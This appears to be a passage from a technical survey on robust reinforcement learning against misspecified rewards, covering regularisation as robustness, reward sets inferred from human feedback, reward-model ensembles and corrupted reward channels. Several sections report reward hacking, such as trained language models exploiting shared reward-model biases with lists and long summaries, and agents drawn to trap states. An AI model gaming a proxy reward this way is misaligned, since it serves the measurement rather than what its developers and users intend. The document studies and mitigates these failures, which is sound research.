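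They also prove that the regularised policy is optimal, in the ordinary sense, for the worst reward, and call this striking. As in the earlier coin-toss example, though, every other policy can be optimal for that reward too. Under a condition that soft actor-critic meets, their worst reward has the form

R(s, a) = V(s) − γ × (expected V of the next state),

where V assigns a number to each state, so every action in state s leads to the same total value, V(s). Brekelmans and colleagues identify the same feature as the indifference condition of game theory, and it is why the best policy in the two-action example faced a worst reward of 0.62 for both actions.

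*Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) starts with a reward set and derives the penalty from it. For each state, the regulariser is the set's support function, the largest loss the set allows for given action probabilities. To recover entropy and KL penalties, the paper lets each action's reward range over an interval that depends on the policy. If the penalty in the worked example is read as a KL penalty, the first action's reward may fall by at most 0.47 and the second's must rise by at least 0.92. This set has the same worst reward as the log-sum-exp set, but it excludes the base reward whenever the policy differs from the reference.

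A penalty does not determine a unique reward set if the set may vary with the policy. For one state and a fixed set, the log-sum-exp set is the largest valid set, because it contains every reward for which the guarantee holds across all policies.

The equivalence does not depend on rectangular sets either. The worst-case return over any compact convex set is the base return minus a convex penalty on the occupancy measure. The coupled norm ball, with its penalty of α‖μ‖_q, is one example.

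*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces uncertain rewards with uncertain utilities, which can be nonlinear functions of the occupancy measure. Reward-robust training is the special case in which the utilities are linear. The paper's main theorems concern gradients and the convergence of algorithms, not a duality with regularisation. But for utilities that are concave in the occupancy measure, such a duality follows from the result of Husain and colleagues. The minimum of several concave functions is concave, so training against the worst utility in a set is again reward-robust training with a penalty on the adversary's choice of reward.

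### Entropy over states

An entropy bonus on actions spreads choices within each state, but the agent may still follow nearly the same route every time. Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, study a bonus on the entropy of the states that the agent visits. Writing α for its strength, they prove that it corresponds to a log-sum-exp limit across states:

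α log(sum over states s of exp(x(s)/α)) ≤ ε + α log S.

Here S is the number of states and x(s) is the cut in state s, averaged over the policy's actions there. Because of the extra α log S, the set contains the base reward for every ε ≥ 0. The cut allowed in one state depends on the cuts in the others.

The set grows with α. As α approaches 0, each state's reward may fall by at most ε, as in a box of equal width, and the policy approaches the one ordinary training selects. As α grows without bound, the only remaining constraint is that the average cut across states is at most ε. With 100 states and ε = 0.1, one state may then lose 10 if the rest stay the same, and more if others rise. The adversary can also cut heavily visited states without limit while raising rarely visited ones, so only a policy that visits all states equally has a finite worst case.

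Ashlag and colleagues also cover entropy over state-action pairs, for which the reward set does not depend on the policy. The table compares the results.

| Work | Penalty | Limit on the adversary | Is the base reward in the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eysenbach and Levine | Policy entropy | Log-sum-exp, averaged over the policy's visits | Only with a large enough ε |
| Husain and colleagues | Any convex penalty on the occupancy measure | A price, with no fixed set | Always available, at a price |
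| Brekelmans and colleagues | KL and related divergences | Weighted log-sum-exp in each state | Yes |
| Derman and colleagues | Policy entropy, KL and norms | For entropy and KL, intervals that depend on the policy | For KL, only if the policy equals the reference; for entropy, no |
| Ashlag and colleagues | Entropy of states, actions or both | Log-sum-exp with the constant built into the budget | Yes |

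Uncertain transitions differ from uncertain rewards. Ashlag and colleagues prove that no regulariser that depends only on the policy and the base transitions can reproduce a worst case over transitions. If every reward is the same, changing the transitions cannot affect the return, so a regulariser that does not depend on the reward would always have to be zero.

### What the experiments measured

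The clearest numbers are for computing time, which Derman and colleagues measured on a 5 × 5 grid. The agent starts in a random square, and an episode ends when it reaches a reward of 1 or a reward of 10. Both rewards and transitions were uncertain, with the same radii at every state-action pair. They compared ordinary planning, planning with their regulariser, and robust planning that solved a minimisation problem at each update, and averaged the results over five seeds.

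Evaluating one fixed policy took 0.008 seconds with the ordinary method, 0.02 with the regulariser and 54.8 with the robust method. The last two gave the same value, as the theory requires. Finding a policy took 0.01, 0.03 and 118.6 seconds, so the regulariser was almost 4,000 times faster than the robust method and about three times slower than the ordinary method, which ignores uncertainty. Much of the gap between the regulariser and the robust method arises because the first uses a formula and the second searches numerically for the same number. A robust planner that used the formula would be fast too. The test used norm balls rather than an entropy or KL set, and it did not measure how the policies fared under a wrong reward.

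Eysenbach and Levine tested reward changes on four simulated control tasks. They scored each policy under the worst reward in their set, R₀ − log π, and only the entropy-regularised agent did well. But a policy's expected return under that reward is its base return plus its entropy, which is exactly what the agent had trained to maximise. The result confirms that training worked, but it would have been the same even if no plausible intended reward were near the set.

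Ashlag and colleagues ran a less circular test, in which they trained agents to cross an empty grid from the top left to a goal at the bottom right, then moved the goal to random squares. For each regulariser, they used the largest strength that reduced performance on the original task by less than 5%, and they ran 25 seeds with 200 test episodes each. Regularising with policy entropy raised the success rate compared with no regularisation, and adding state entropy raised it further, especially for goals far from the original one.

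This result supports the claim that wider coverage helps when the reward moves. It is weaker evidence for the guarantee, because the score averages over random goals instead of measuring the worst case. The formula also suggests that the guarantee can be weak here. With 100 states, a goal worth 1 and α = 0.1, the set includes the reward with a moved goal only when ε is at least about 0.54. The guarantee then subtracts 0.54 from the reward at every step, which leaves little because no step's reward can exceed 1.

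State entropy is also harder to estimate than policy entropy. In a second set of tests, where an obstacle blocked a robot arm's usual path, state entropy lost its clear advantage over policy entropy when it was estimated from only four runs at a time, although performance on the original task hardly changed. With a single run, a policy can best raise the estimate by following one long, fixed route through many states, even though the bonus is meant to produce varied behaviour.

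### What designers gain from the equivalence

Policy entropy and KL penalties take little compute because they need no second player or inner minimisation, and existing software already supports both. In their work on behaviour-discriminative shaping, Liu and colleagues show that the correspondence between penalties and reward sets extends to an objective that takes reward shaping into account.

The set's log-sum-exp form, however, comes from the algebra of the penalty, not from studying how written rewards go wrong, and λ is usually tuned for exploration or stability. With four actions, λ = 0.01 and a uniform reference policy, no reward in the KL set at ε = 0 is more than 0.014 below the base reward for any action. A bonus of that size may well help exploration, but it offers little protection against misspecification.

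A KL penalty towards an uneven reference policy implies a reward set that is closer to a real belief about the reward. If the reference takes one action 90% of the time and another 10%, then with λ = 1 and ε = 0 the first action's reward can fall by at most 0.11 and the second's by up to 2.30. This amounts to trusting the base reward for common actions and doubting it for rare ones, which is sensible when designers checked or fitted the reward on the reference policy's behaviour.

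The same set also assumes that, in every state, the reference policy's expected immediate reward is at least as high under the intended reward as under the base reward. It therefore excludes any reward that falls below the base reward for every action in a state, such as one where a car has already waited on a ramp for an hour. The set can include such an error only as an equivalent reward that penalizes the actions leading to the state. Designers who expect the base reward to overvalue certain states need a larger budget, a penalty on state visits, or a set built from evidence about those states.

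## How are reward sets built from human choices, demonstrations and ratings?

A norm ball or a KL penalty defines a reward set by formula, without evidence about what people want. Designers can often get such evidence by watching someone do the task, asking people to compare outcomes, or looking at the conditions under which they themselves wrote the base reward. Each observation makes some rewards less plausible, and the uncertainty set contains those that remain plausible.

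### Rewards that explain what someone did

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour, which rarely settles the answer. A driver who lets others merge may want shorter journeys for everyone or may just dislike braking hard. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work with the feasible set, which contains every reward that fits all the feedback. Each item of feedback imposes a condition:

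| Feedback | Condition on the reward R |
|---|---|
| Someone follows policy π_E, assumed optimal | J(π_E, R) equals the best return under R |
| Someone follows π_E, assumed within t of optimal | J(π_E, R) is at least the best return minus t |
| Someone says that outcome B is at least as good as A | The return of B is at least the return of A |
| People choose A over B with probability q | The return of A minus that of B is log(q/(1 − q)) |

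The last row uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of choosing an outcome is a logistic function of the difference in returns. If people choose A over B three times out of four, A's return must be log 3, or about 1.10, higher than B's. All four conditions define convex sets, which makes worst cases easier to compute.

The set depends heavily on what designers assume about the person. Take someone who picks the first of two options 80% of the time, with no later consequences. If this person is a perfect optimiser, the options must be equally good, since otherwise the person would never pick the worse one. A common alternative is that the person maximises reward plus entropy, and then the first option must be better by log 4, or about 1.39. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, use a known formula for the whole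 feasible set under this second assumption:

R_t(s, a) = log π(a|s) + ν_t(s) − γ × (expected ν_{t+1} of the next state).

The time step is t, and ν can be any number for each state at each step, except that it must be zero at the end. Different choices of ν give different rewards that all rank policies in the same order. Shehab and colleagues then pick one reward from the set, such as the one that changes least often over time.

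Lazzati and Metelli keep the whole set and minimise the largest loss under any reward in it. When the task is to choose a policy, this loss is regret. Maximising the worst-case return would not distinguish between policies, because every policy would have a worst-case return of 0. Lazzati and Metelli restrict rewards to between 0 and 1, and a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any demonstration that designers assume to be optimal, since it makes every policy optimal. But the demonstrated policy has zero regret under every reward in the set, as long as the environment stays the same. In a new environment, the smallest achievable worst-case regret measures how much the feedback leaves undetermined.

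Their worked example estimates how strongly a person prefers one driving policy to another. The road has three lanes containing balls, squares and triangles, which the person values at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. One policy always steers right, the other always steers left, and the true preference for steering right is 0.39. Given one demonstration and five comparisons, the feasible set allows any preference from −0.62 to 1.02. The midpoint, 0.20, can be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas an estimate from an arbitrary reward in the set could be wrong by up to 1.64. The range includes zero, so the feedback does not determine which policy the person prefers.

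### The written reward as evidence

Designers usually test a reward in the situations they have in mind and keep it if the behaviour looks right. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) infer from this that a written reward is good evidence of what the designer wants in those situations and no evidence of what they want in others.

In their example, an engineer writes a reward for a robot that must reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. Her training maps contain grass, dirt and targets. The robot later meets lava, which she never considered. The reward of a path is w·φ, where φ counts features such as the number of grass squares and w gives each feature a weight. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that an engineer whose true weights are w writes the weights w̃ with probability

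P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β × w·φ̃).

Here φ̃ is the average feature count of the behaviour that w̃ produces on the training maps, and β measures how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ̃) / Z(w),

where P(w) is the prior and Z(w) adds up the same exponential over all the rewards she could have written.

The training maps have no lava, so the lava count in φ̃ is zero whatever reward the designer writes, and the lava weight drops out of both the exponential and Z(w). If the prior treats the weights as independent, the robot's belief about the lava weight stays the same as its prior, even if the written reward gives lava a weight of 0. Its belief about the grass weight changes, because a different grass weight would have led to different training behaviour.

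The robot draws a sample of weights from this distribution and chooses the path with the highest worst-case reward. In an invented example, crossing one lava square avoids a detour of six dirt squares, each with a reward of −1, and the sampled lava weights range from −10 to 10. The lava path's reward could be as low as −10, compared with −6 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour. If it averaged the weights instead, lava's reward would be about 0 and the robot would drive through.

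Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on maps that were 5% lava. Their robot entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. It also did better in a harder version without a lava feature, where the robot received 50 noisy measurements of each square. In that version, both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as grass, dirt or target, because it could label lava as a target.

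The method can choose the worst-case weights once for the whole path, which gives a coupled set, or separately at each step, which gives a rectangular one. The rectangular version was substantially more robust in a preliminary comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that its extra caution makes up for the robot's limited sample of weights. One sampled weight vector is unlikely to be pessimistic about every kind of terrain at once, but choosing the worst vector at each step can combine the worst parts of several.

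Designers also have to choose a baseline for measuring worst cases. If they shift the features so that one action scores 0 under every weight, the robot takes that action unless another action beats it under every weight. In the preliminary comparison, scoring paths relative to the average behaviour on the training maps worked best.

The robot avoids unfamiliar things whether they are good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it would avoid a giant pot of gold. They propose asking the designer follow-up questions, an idea that *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) takes up.

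### Disagreement among learned reward models

Developers of language models often learn the base reward from comparisons. People say which of two responses to a prompt is better, and the developers fit a reward model that predicts these choices. They then train the language model to score highly under the reward model, with a KL penalty for moving away from a reference policy. To see where the reward model might be wrong, they can fit several reward models to the same comparisons with different random seeds and use this ensemble as the uncertainty set.

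*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) studied three ways to combine the scores from an ensemble's members: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Taking the minimum separately for each response treats the ensemble as a rectangular set. In the earlier coin-toss example, choosing each option half the time would then earn 0 per step instead of 0.5, because the adversary could use a different reward function for each option.

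The minimum is meaningful only if the members' scores are on a common scale. Comparisons reveal only differences between responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 to all of a member's scores for that prompt would fit the data equally well. Those scores would then probably be too high to affect the minimum. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) fixes the scale by adding a term to the fitting objective that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

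All three rules are versions of one formula, according to Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*. An adversary reweights the members and pays λ times the KL divergence from their original weights, which gives the response a score of

−λ log(average over members of exp(−score/λ)).

This approaches the mean as λ grows and the minimum as λ shrinks. If the scores are Gaussian, it equals the mean minus 1/(2λ) times the variance.

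If eight of ten ensemble members score a response 1 and two score it −1, the mean is 0.6. With λ = 1, the formula gives 0.18 and the variance rule gives 0.24, so the approximation is good. With λ = 0.2, the formula gives −0.68 but the variance rule gives −1.18, which is lower than any member's score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because five members are too few to estimate the finer shape of the distribution. A variance estimated from five members is also unreliable, with a typical error of about 71%. The paper is theoretical and does not test the recommendation.

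Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, found optimising only the worst case too conservative. They trained a reward model with five heads, each of which gives a mean score and a standard deviation. The base reward is the mean from the most confident head. Their objective is c times the return under the base reward plus (1 − c) times the worst-case return over the ensemble. Because return is linear in the reward, this is equivalent to max-min training on a smaller set, with every member moved a fraction c of the way towards the base reward.

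The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was trained for 800 steps at each of six values of c. Compared with training on the base reward alone, average benchmark accuracy was 2.42% higher with c = 0.4 and 2.03% higher with c = 0.6. After 200 steps, the gains were 0.99% and 1.40%, respectively. The benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning, so they only indirectly measure whether people would prefer the responses.

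Eisenstein and colleagues measured quality more directly and found less benefit from pessimism. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models from five separately pretrained models, with five fine-tuning seeds each. They generated several summaries of each post, kept the one with the highest score, and had a larger reward model compare it with a summary from the original policy. At the largest size, the selected summaries won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared a pretrained model, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. These ensembles averaged their members' scores. Averaging usually did about as well as any other way of combining scores, while taking the minimum generally did worse.

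Designers can also put a confidence region around one reward model. If the model scores a response as w·φ, where φ lists features that the network has learned, the region contains all weights w with

(w − ŵ)ᵀ Σ (w − ŵ) ≤ α².

The fitted weights are ŵ, a response's features are φ, and Σ measures how much evidence the comparisons give about each weight. The worst-case score is ŵ·φ − α√(φᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ), where α sets the size of the uncertainty set. The set is an L2 ball reshaped by the data. If Σ has diagonal entries of 100 and 1 for two features and zeros elsewhere, the worst case subtracts 0.1α from a response with one unit of only the first feature and α from a response with one unit of only the second. Hahami and colleagues favour a Bayesian version because its uncertainty is Gaussian, which makes their variance rule exact. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) also builds uncertainty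 into policy training, estimating it with ensembles or by prompting language models.

### When the model of human behaviour is wrong

A large set built from data can still exclude the intended reward, and more data of the same kind may not fix this. One cause is a wrong assumption about how people choose. Suppose a person discounts the future by a factor of 0.9 per step, but the designers assume 0.95. The person takes an outcome worth 1 now over one worth 2 in ten steps, because 2 × 0.9¹⁰ is only about 0.70. Under the designers' assumption, that choice makes sense only if the later outcome is worth at most 1.67. The feasible set therefore excludes the true value of 2, however often the person repeats the choice. If the designers allowed the person to fall short of the best return by up to 0.2, the set would include the true value, along with many other rewards.

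In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study such errors in general and give exact conditions under which a reward inferred with the wrong behavioural model stays within a chosen distance of the true one. They conclude that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward. They avoid L2 distance because a tiny reward and its negative are close in L2 but rank policies in opposite orders.

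A near-tie shows how a small error can have this effect. Under the entropy model, someone who picks the first of two options 50.1% of the time values it 0.004 more than the second. A drop of 0.2 percentage points, to 49.9%, reverses the inferred preference, and also reverses the ranking of the policies if nothing else distinguishes them. This does little harm if the options are almost equally good, but a lot if the person has a strong preference that the behavioural model fails to capture.

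Designers cannot recover both the reward and the behavioural model from one data set with only a general preference for simple explanations, according to a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that Skalse and Abate cite.

Inverse reward design has a similar weakness because it considers only rewards that are linear in the chosen features. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the features were the red, green and blue values of each square, probably no reward in the set would represent the true one well.

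### When every reward model makes the same mistake

An ensemble reveals errors only where its members differ. If every member's score for a response is 2 too high, then the mean, the minimum and the formula of Hahami and colleagues are all 2 too high, and the variance doesn't change.

Eisenstein and colleagues found five such errors after training language models against ensembles of reward models. When they trained an assistant to be helpful, roughly 50% of its answers were in list format, compared with about 8% in the human comparison data. Models trained to write high-quality summaries made them twice as long and copied more of the original text. Models trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers. The reward models in each ensemble all scored these changes as improvements, even when they had been pretrained with different seeds. This was probably because training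 pushed the responses far from the comparison data, where the reward models all extrapolated in the same wrong direction.

A confidence region has the same limitation, because it covers the error from having a limited number of comparisons but not error in the choice of features. If people care about something the features do not capture, more comparisons shrink the region around the wrong reward.

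### Does measured uncertainty bound the error?

Methods that discount uncertain rewards rely on uncertainty being high wherever the reward is badly wrong. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, states this as an explicit assumption:

expected |proxy reward − true reward| at (s, a) ≤ f(σ_m(s, a), σ_h(s, a)).

Here σ_m is the disagreement among the agent's value estimates, σ_h is the disagreement among human annotators, and f increases in both. The method divides the estimated value of each action by 1 plus a multiple of the combined uncertainty. This lowers the score of an uncertain action if its value is positive, as a worst case would, but raises it if the value is negative. For example, an action worth −10 scores −5 when the divisor is 2.

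Singha tested the method on grids with trap squares that give a high proxy reward but are bad under the true reward. On a 10 × 10 grid, the agent trained with this method visited traps 274 times in the last 100 episodes, compared with about 4,290 times for a standard deep Q-learning agent. This is a 93.6% reduction, averaged over ten seeds.

This test's design largely built in the assumption. Each of the three simulated annotators reported the true reward plus random noise. The third annotator's noise had a standard deviation of 1.0 on trap squares and 0.2 everywhere else, so high disagreement marked the traps. A comparison on a smaller grid gives some evidence that does not depend on this design. Discounting by the agent's own uncertainty alone cut trap visits from about 15 to 4, and adding the annotators' signal cut them to about 0.

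An agent can also avoid traps without completing the task. On the smaller grid, the method's average return was 9.1 under the proxy reward and −4.0 under the true one. Reaching the goal adds 10 and each step subtracts 0.1, so 9.1 is consistent with walking almost straight to the goal, and −4.0 with wandering for all 40 steps without reaching it. The paper does not explain the difference.

The assumption is most plausible when errors come from scarce data and the models fill the gaps differently, or when a task is ambiguous and annotators interpret it differently. It fails when people or models share a bias. In the list-format example, the ensemble agreed on a proxy reward that was wrong. Human raters can share biases too. Yan and colleagues found that human annotators' scores agreed with those of domain experts only about 70% of the time, and AI annotators' scores about 64% of the time. If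 the annotators all differ from the experts in the same way, σ_h is zero and the method applies no discount for the error. To detect such errors, developers need judgements from outside the original group of raters, including judgements of the trained policy's responses.

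## What happens when the set is too large?

Designers who fear that all their annotators or reward models share a bias have good reason to enlarge the uncertainty set. But as the set grows, the worst case depends less on the base reward and more on the shape of the set. Beyond some size, the base reward has almost no influence on which policy training produces.

### One decision at three radii

Suppose an agent in a single state chooses among actions A, B and C, which have base rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, and the uncertainty set is an L2 ball of radius α centered on these three rewards. The worst-case return per step is the expected base reward minus α times the L2 norm of the action probabilities. That norm is 1 for always taking A, √(0.25 + 0.25) ≈ 0.707 for splitting evenly between A and B, and √(3/9) ≈ 0.577 for choosing uniformly among all three.

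| Policy | Worst case | α = 0.1 | α = 1 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 − α | 0.900 | 0 | −4.000 |
| Half A, half B | 0.95 − 0.707α | 0.879 | 0.243 | −2.586 |
| Uniform | 0.633 − 0.577α | 0.576 | 0.056 | −2.253 |

Of the three policies, always taking A is best at α = 0.1, the even split is best at α = 1, and the uniform policy is best at α = 5. The best policy changes at about α = 0.17 and α = 2.44.

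The even split hedges between two actions that look almost equally good, and it gives up only 0.05 per step under the base reward. The uniform policy gives up 0.37 and takes C a third of the time, although the base reward gives no reason to take C. In exchange, at α = 5, it raises the worst case from −2.59 to −2.25.

When the policy can mix A, B and C in any proportion, the pattern is the same but changes more smoothly with α. The best policy always chooses A up to α = 0.1. At α = 1, it chooses A about 54% of the time and B about 46%. It starts to include C at about α = 1.35. At α = 5, it chooses A, B and C about 38%, 36% and 26% of the time, and at α = 100 the shares are 33.5%, 33.5% and 33.0%.

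Dividing the worst-case return by α leaves the ranking of policies unchanged and gives the expected base reward divided by α, minus the norm of the policy's occupancy measure. As α grows, the base-reward term approaches zero and training only minimises the norm. Swapping the base rewards of A and C would lead to the same limit. With many states, the limit is a policy whose occupancy measure has the smallest possible norm. That policy depends on the transitions and the starting states, but not on the reward the designers wrote.

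Sets of other shapes cause different problems when they are too large. A box with the same width for every reward never changes the policy in a continuing task, so enlarging it only lowers the guaranteed return. Enlarging a KL set pushes the policy towards the reference policy.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) analysed the extreme case, where the reward the agent observes might be wrong in any way. In one of their examples, shower water makes a household robot's reward sensor fail and give the highest possible reading. They give each state a true reward and a corruption function that turns the true reward into the observed reward. The observed reward corresponds to the base reward, and the true reward to the intended one.

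Their theorem assumes a finite number of states and rewards that take evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. It also assumes that every true reward function and every corruption function is possible. Under these assumptions, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent, for any starting state and any number of steps. This includes agents that learn from everything they have observed.

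The proof pairs each situation with its mirror image. If the true reward in a state is 0.8, it is 0.2 in the mirror image, and a different corruption function produces the same observed reward. The agent sees the same thing in both, so it behaves the same way. Its true rewards in the two situations add up to 1 at each step, and therefore to t after t steps.

Take the situation with the largest gap between the best achievable total, M, and the worst, m. The best achievable total in its mirror image is t − m. The agent's two regrets therefore add up to M + (t − m) − t = M − m, so at least one of them is at least (M − m)/2, half the regret of the worst possible agent.

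In an invented version with two rooms and ten steps, the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. If it spends a fraction x of its time in the shower, its regret is 10(1 − x) if the readings are right and 10x if they are reversed. Its worst-case regret is lowest at x = ½, where it equals 5, and the robot can achieve that by tossing a coin without looking at the readings.

When the set contains every reward between −1 and 1, all policies have the same worst-case return. Everitt and colleagues prove that worst-case regret does differ between policies, but by no more than a factor of two. They do not find this surprising, since allowing every corruption function removes any connection between observed and true rewards. They use the theorem to argue that designers must state what that connection is.

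### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

One candidate set is an L∞ ball, which assumes that each true reward lies within ε of the observed one. Everitt and colleagues reject this assumption because all their motivating examples violate it. In one, the shower may give the highest possible observed reward while its true reward is zero.

One approach limits the number of reward errors rather than their size. At most q states can have corrupt rewards, which may be wrong by any amount, and designers may also declare some states safe. The uncertainty set is coupled because the limit of q applies across all states together.

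This limit is not enough, even in an easy environment where the agent can reach and stay in any state and many states give high rewards. Everitt and colleagues construct a case with only two corrupt states in which an ordinary agent has an average regret of 1 − 1/N per step, where N is the number of states not declared safe. With 100 such states, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1. A Bayesian agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about true ones does equally badly, because after exploring it settles on one state, which may be corrupt.

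Their remedy is quantilisation: the agent picks a state at random from all those with an observed reward above a threshold, and stays there. With the threshold at 1 − √(q/S), where S is the number of states, the average regret is at most

1 − (1 − √(q/S))².

Suppose one of 1,000 states is corrupt. The threshold is about 0.968, and because high rewards are common, at least 32 states exceed it. The chance of picking the corrupt one is therefore at most about 3%, so the expected true reward is at least 0.968 × 0.968 ≈ 0.94 and the regret is at most about 0.06. If 100 of the 1,000 states are corrupt, the bound on regret rises to 0.53.

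The agent has to randomise over the states where it collects reward, and randomising over actions may not help. In another of their examples, one action leads to an honest state with a reward just below 1, and every other action leads to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. A policy that mixes its actions spends nearly all its time in the corrupt state, however much it mixes. An entropy bonus on actions has the same weakness. A quantilising agent instead chooses between the two states with equal probability.

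The bound assumes that the agent can stay in one state and keep collecting reward, which Everitt and colleagues say is rarely true outside toy problems. They define a version without that assumption but consider it impractical to compute.

Better feedback can do more than randomisation. If the agent can learn about a state's reward from elsewhere, for example by asking a person in the kitchen about the shower, it can check the reading it gets in the shower. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn the whole true reward function if it can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than 2q states, where q is the maximum number of corrupt states. With one corrupt state, observations from three states are enough, because at least two of them are true. The result covers faulty sensors but not people who all misjudge the same thing.

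### Setting the radius from a failure probability

Designers seldom know q or α, but they may know what chance of failure, δ, they would accept. *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* (Delage and Mannor, 2010) uses δ to define a percentile criterion. Under this criterion, designers choose the policy with the highest value y such that its return is at least y with probability 1 − δ, given their beliefs about the unknown quantities.

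Finding this policy is NP-hard in general, even when only the rewards are uncertain, according to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016). But if beliefs about the rewards are Gaussian and the transitions are known, the problem becomes a second-order cone program, a type of convex problem that computers can solve efficiently.

The Gaussian case also yields a radius. Suppose the designers believe that each base reward has an independent error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. As in the tests by Gadot and colleagues, Gaussian errors make each policy's return Gaussian, here with standard deviation σ‖μ‖₂. With δ = 0.05, the return exceeds

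J(π, R₀) − 1.64σ‖μ‖₂

with probability 95%, and this is the worst-case return over a coupled L2 ball of radius 1.64σ.

Designers can also check whether a radius is reasonable by solving the formula for σ. In the three-action example, α = 5 corresponds to σ ≈ 3, which assumes that a typical error is three times the gap between the best and worst actions. If errors are that large, the base reward is unlikely to be much help.

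### Fitting the set to the decision

A more familiar choice is the smallest ball that contains the intended reward with 95% probability. Under the same Gaussian beliefs, its radius is 2.80σ for three rewards and 11.2σ for 100, whereas the percentile radius is 1.64σ regardless of the number of rewards. With three rewards and σ = 0.6, the ball has a radius of 1.68, and max-min training on it produces a policy that takes C about 9% of the time. Training with the percentile radius, 0.99, produces a policy that never takes C.

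The smaller ball can offer the same 95% guarantee because it doesn't have to contain the intended reward. The guarantee fails only if the chosen policy scores lower under the intended reward than under every reward in the set. A ball of radius 1.64σ contains the intended reward 56% of the time with three rewards and almost never with 100. It still gives a valid 95% bound for the policy that training selects, though not one that holds for all policies at once.

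*Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) makes this argument for uncertain transitions. A confidence region protects every policy and every value function (the expected return from each state), although designers will deploy only one policy. The paper's algorithm starts with a few candidate value functions, builds a small set that is safe for them, and solves for the robust policy. If the set is not safe for that policy's own value function, the algorithm adds this function to the list and repeats. This loop may never finish, in which case the algorithm can fall back on ordinary confidence regions where necessary.

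One test used a single action leading to five possible states, with 200 simulated data sets and a target of 95% confidence. A well-sized set should have failed about 5% of the time. The confidence regions never failed, which means they were too large. The fitted sets failed 5% of the time. On two complete decision problems, the fitted sets gave tighter bounds than the confidence regions but also never failed, so they were still too cautious.

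The algorithm assumes known rewards, so designers cannot apply it directly to reward misspecification. The argument still applies, and is simpler, because known transitions fix a policy's occupancy measure and designers need only the distribution of a single number, the policy's return. But the bound is no better than the beliefs behind it, and a proxy's errors may not be centred on the base reward.

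*Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) uses nested sets, each with its own confidence level, instead of a single radius. For rewards and L2 balls, this is equivalent to using one ball whose radius is a weighted average of the radii. If designers are 80% sure that the true reward lies within 0.5 of their estimate and certain that it lies within 5, the worst expected return is the same as for a single ball of radius 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.4.

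### Excluding implausible rewards

Designers can remove the parts of a set they find implausible instead of shrinking it in every direction. Hwang and Hong (2023) did this for transitions in *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning*. They began with a commonly used set in which, with some probability at each step, the adversary may move the agent to any state. The worst destination is therefore the same from every state, so the set adds nearly the same penalty at every step, much like a box of equal width.

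On a grid beside a cliff, an ordinary agent learned to walk along the edge, while an agent trained on the unrestricted set failed to learn a robust route. Hwang and Hong then let the adversary move the agent only to states the agent could reach in one step in the training environment. The penalty now applied only near the cliff, and the agent took a path well away from the edge.

The rule of excluding moves that never happen in the simulator does not carry over to rewards. Such moves are probably impossible outside the simulator too, but reward errors often appear in situations nobody recorded, such as a car waiting indefinitely on a ramp.

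Designers may still know how some outcomes compare. In the three-action example at α = 5, suppose they are sure that C is no better than A or B, and they remove every reward that contradicts this. Splitting evenly between A and B then guarantees −2.22, the same as the best policy for the full ball. This split earns 0.95 per step under the base reward, while the full-ball policy earns 0.70. Removing those rewards does not raise the best guarantee, but the agent no longer has to take C to get it.

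### Calibrating a radius from data

Much of the work on reward sets leaves the radius for the user to choose. Liu and colleagues, in their paper on behaviour-discriminative shaping, describe it only as the parameter that controls the level of robustness. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 try to derive the radius from data, but few of them concern rewards.

The most direct approach is *LatentCP-DPO* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to direct preference optimisation, a way of training language models on human comparisons without a separate reward model. Basic conformal prediction measures a model's errors on held-out cases and uses a high quantile of those errors as the margin. With 99 held-out errors, the next error has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest, provided the new case comes from the same source as the others.

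*LatentCP-DPO* bounds the trained policy's shortfall by three terms, which come from the limits of the policy class, the conformal uncertainty and the size of the optimisation sample. Developers can enlarge that sample without paying for human labels. But the paper also proves that, when comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model, the conformal bias can in the worst case persist however large the sample grows.

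Hahami and colleagues remove a setting differently, by letting the KL coefficient determine how heavily to penalise the variance of an ensemble's scores. This makes the penalty consistent with the rest of the objective but does not tie it to measured errors, since developers usually tune the KL coefficient for other reasons.

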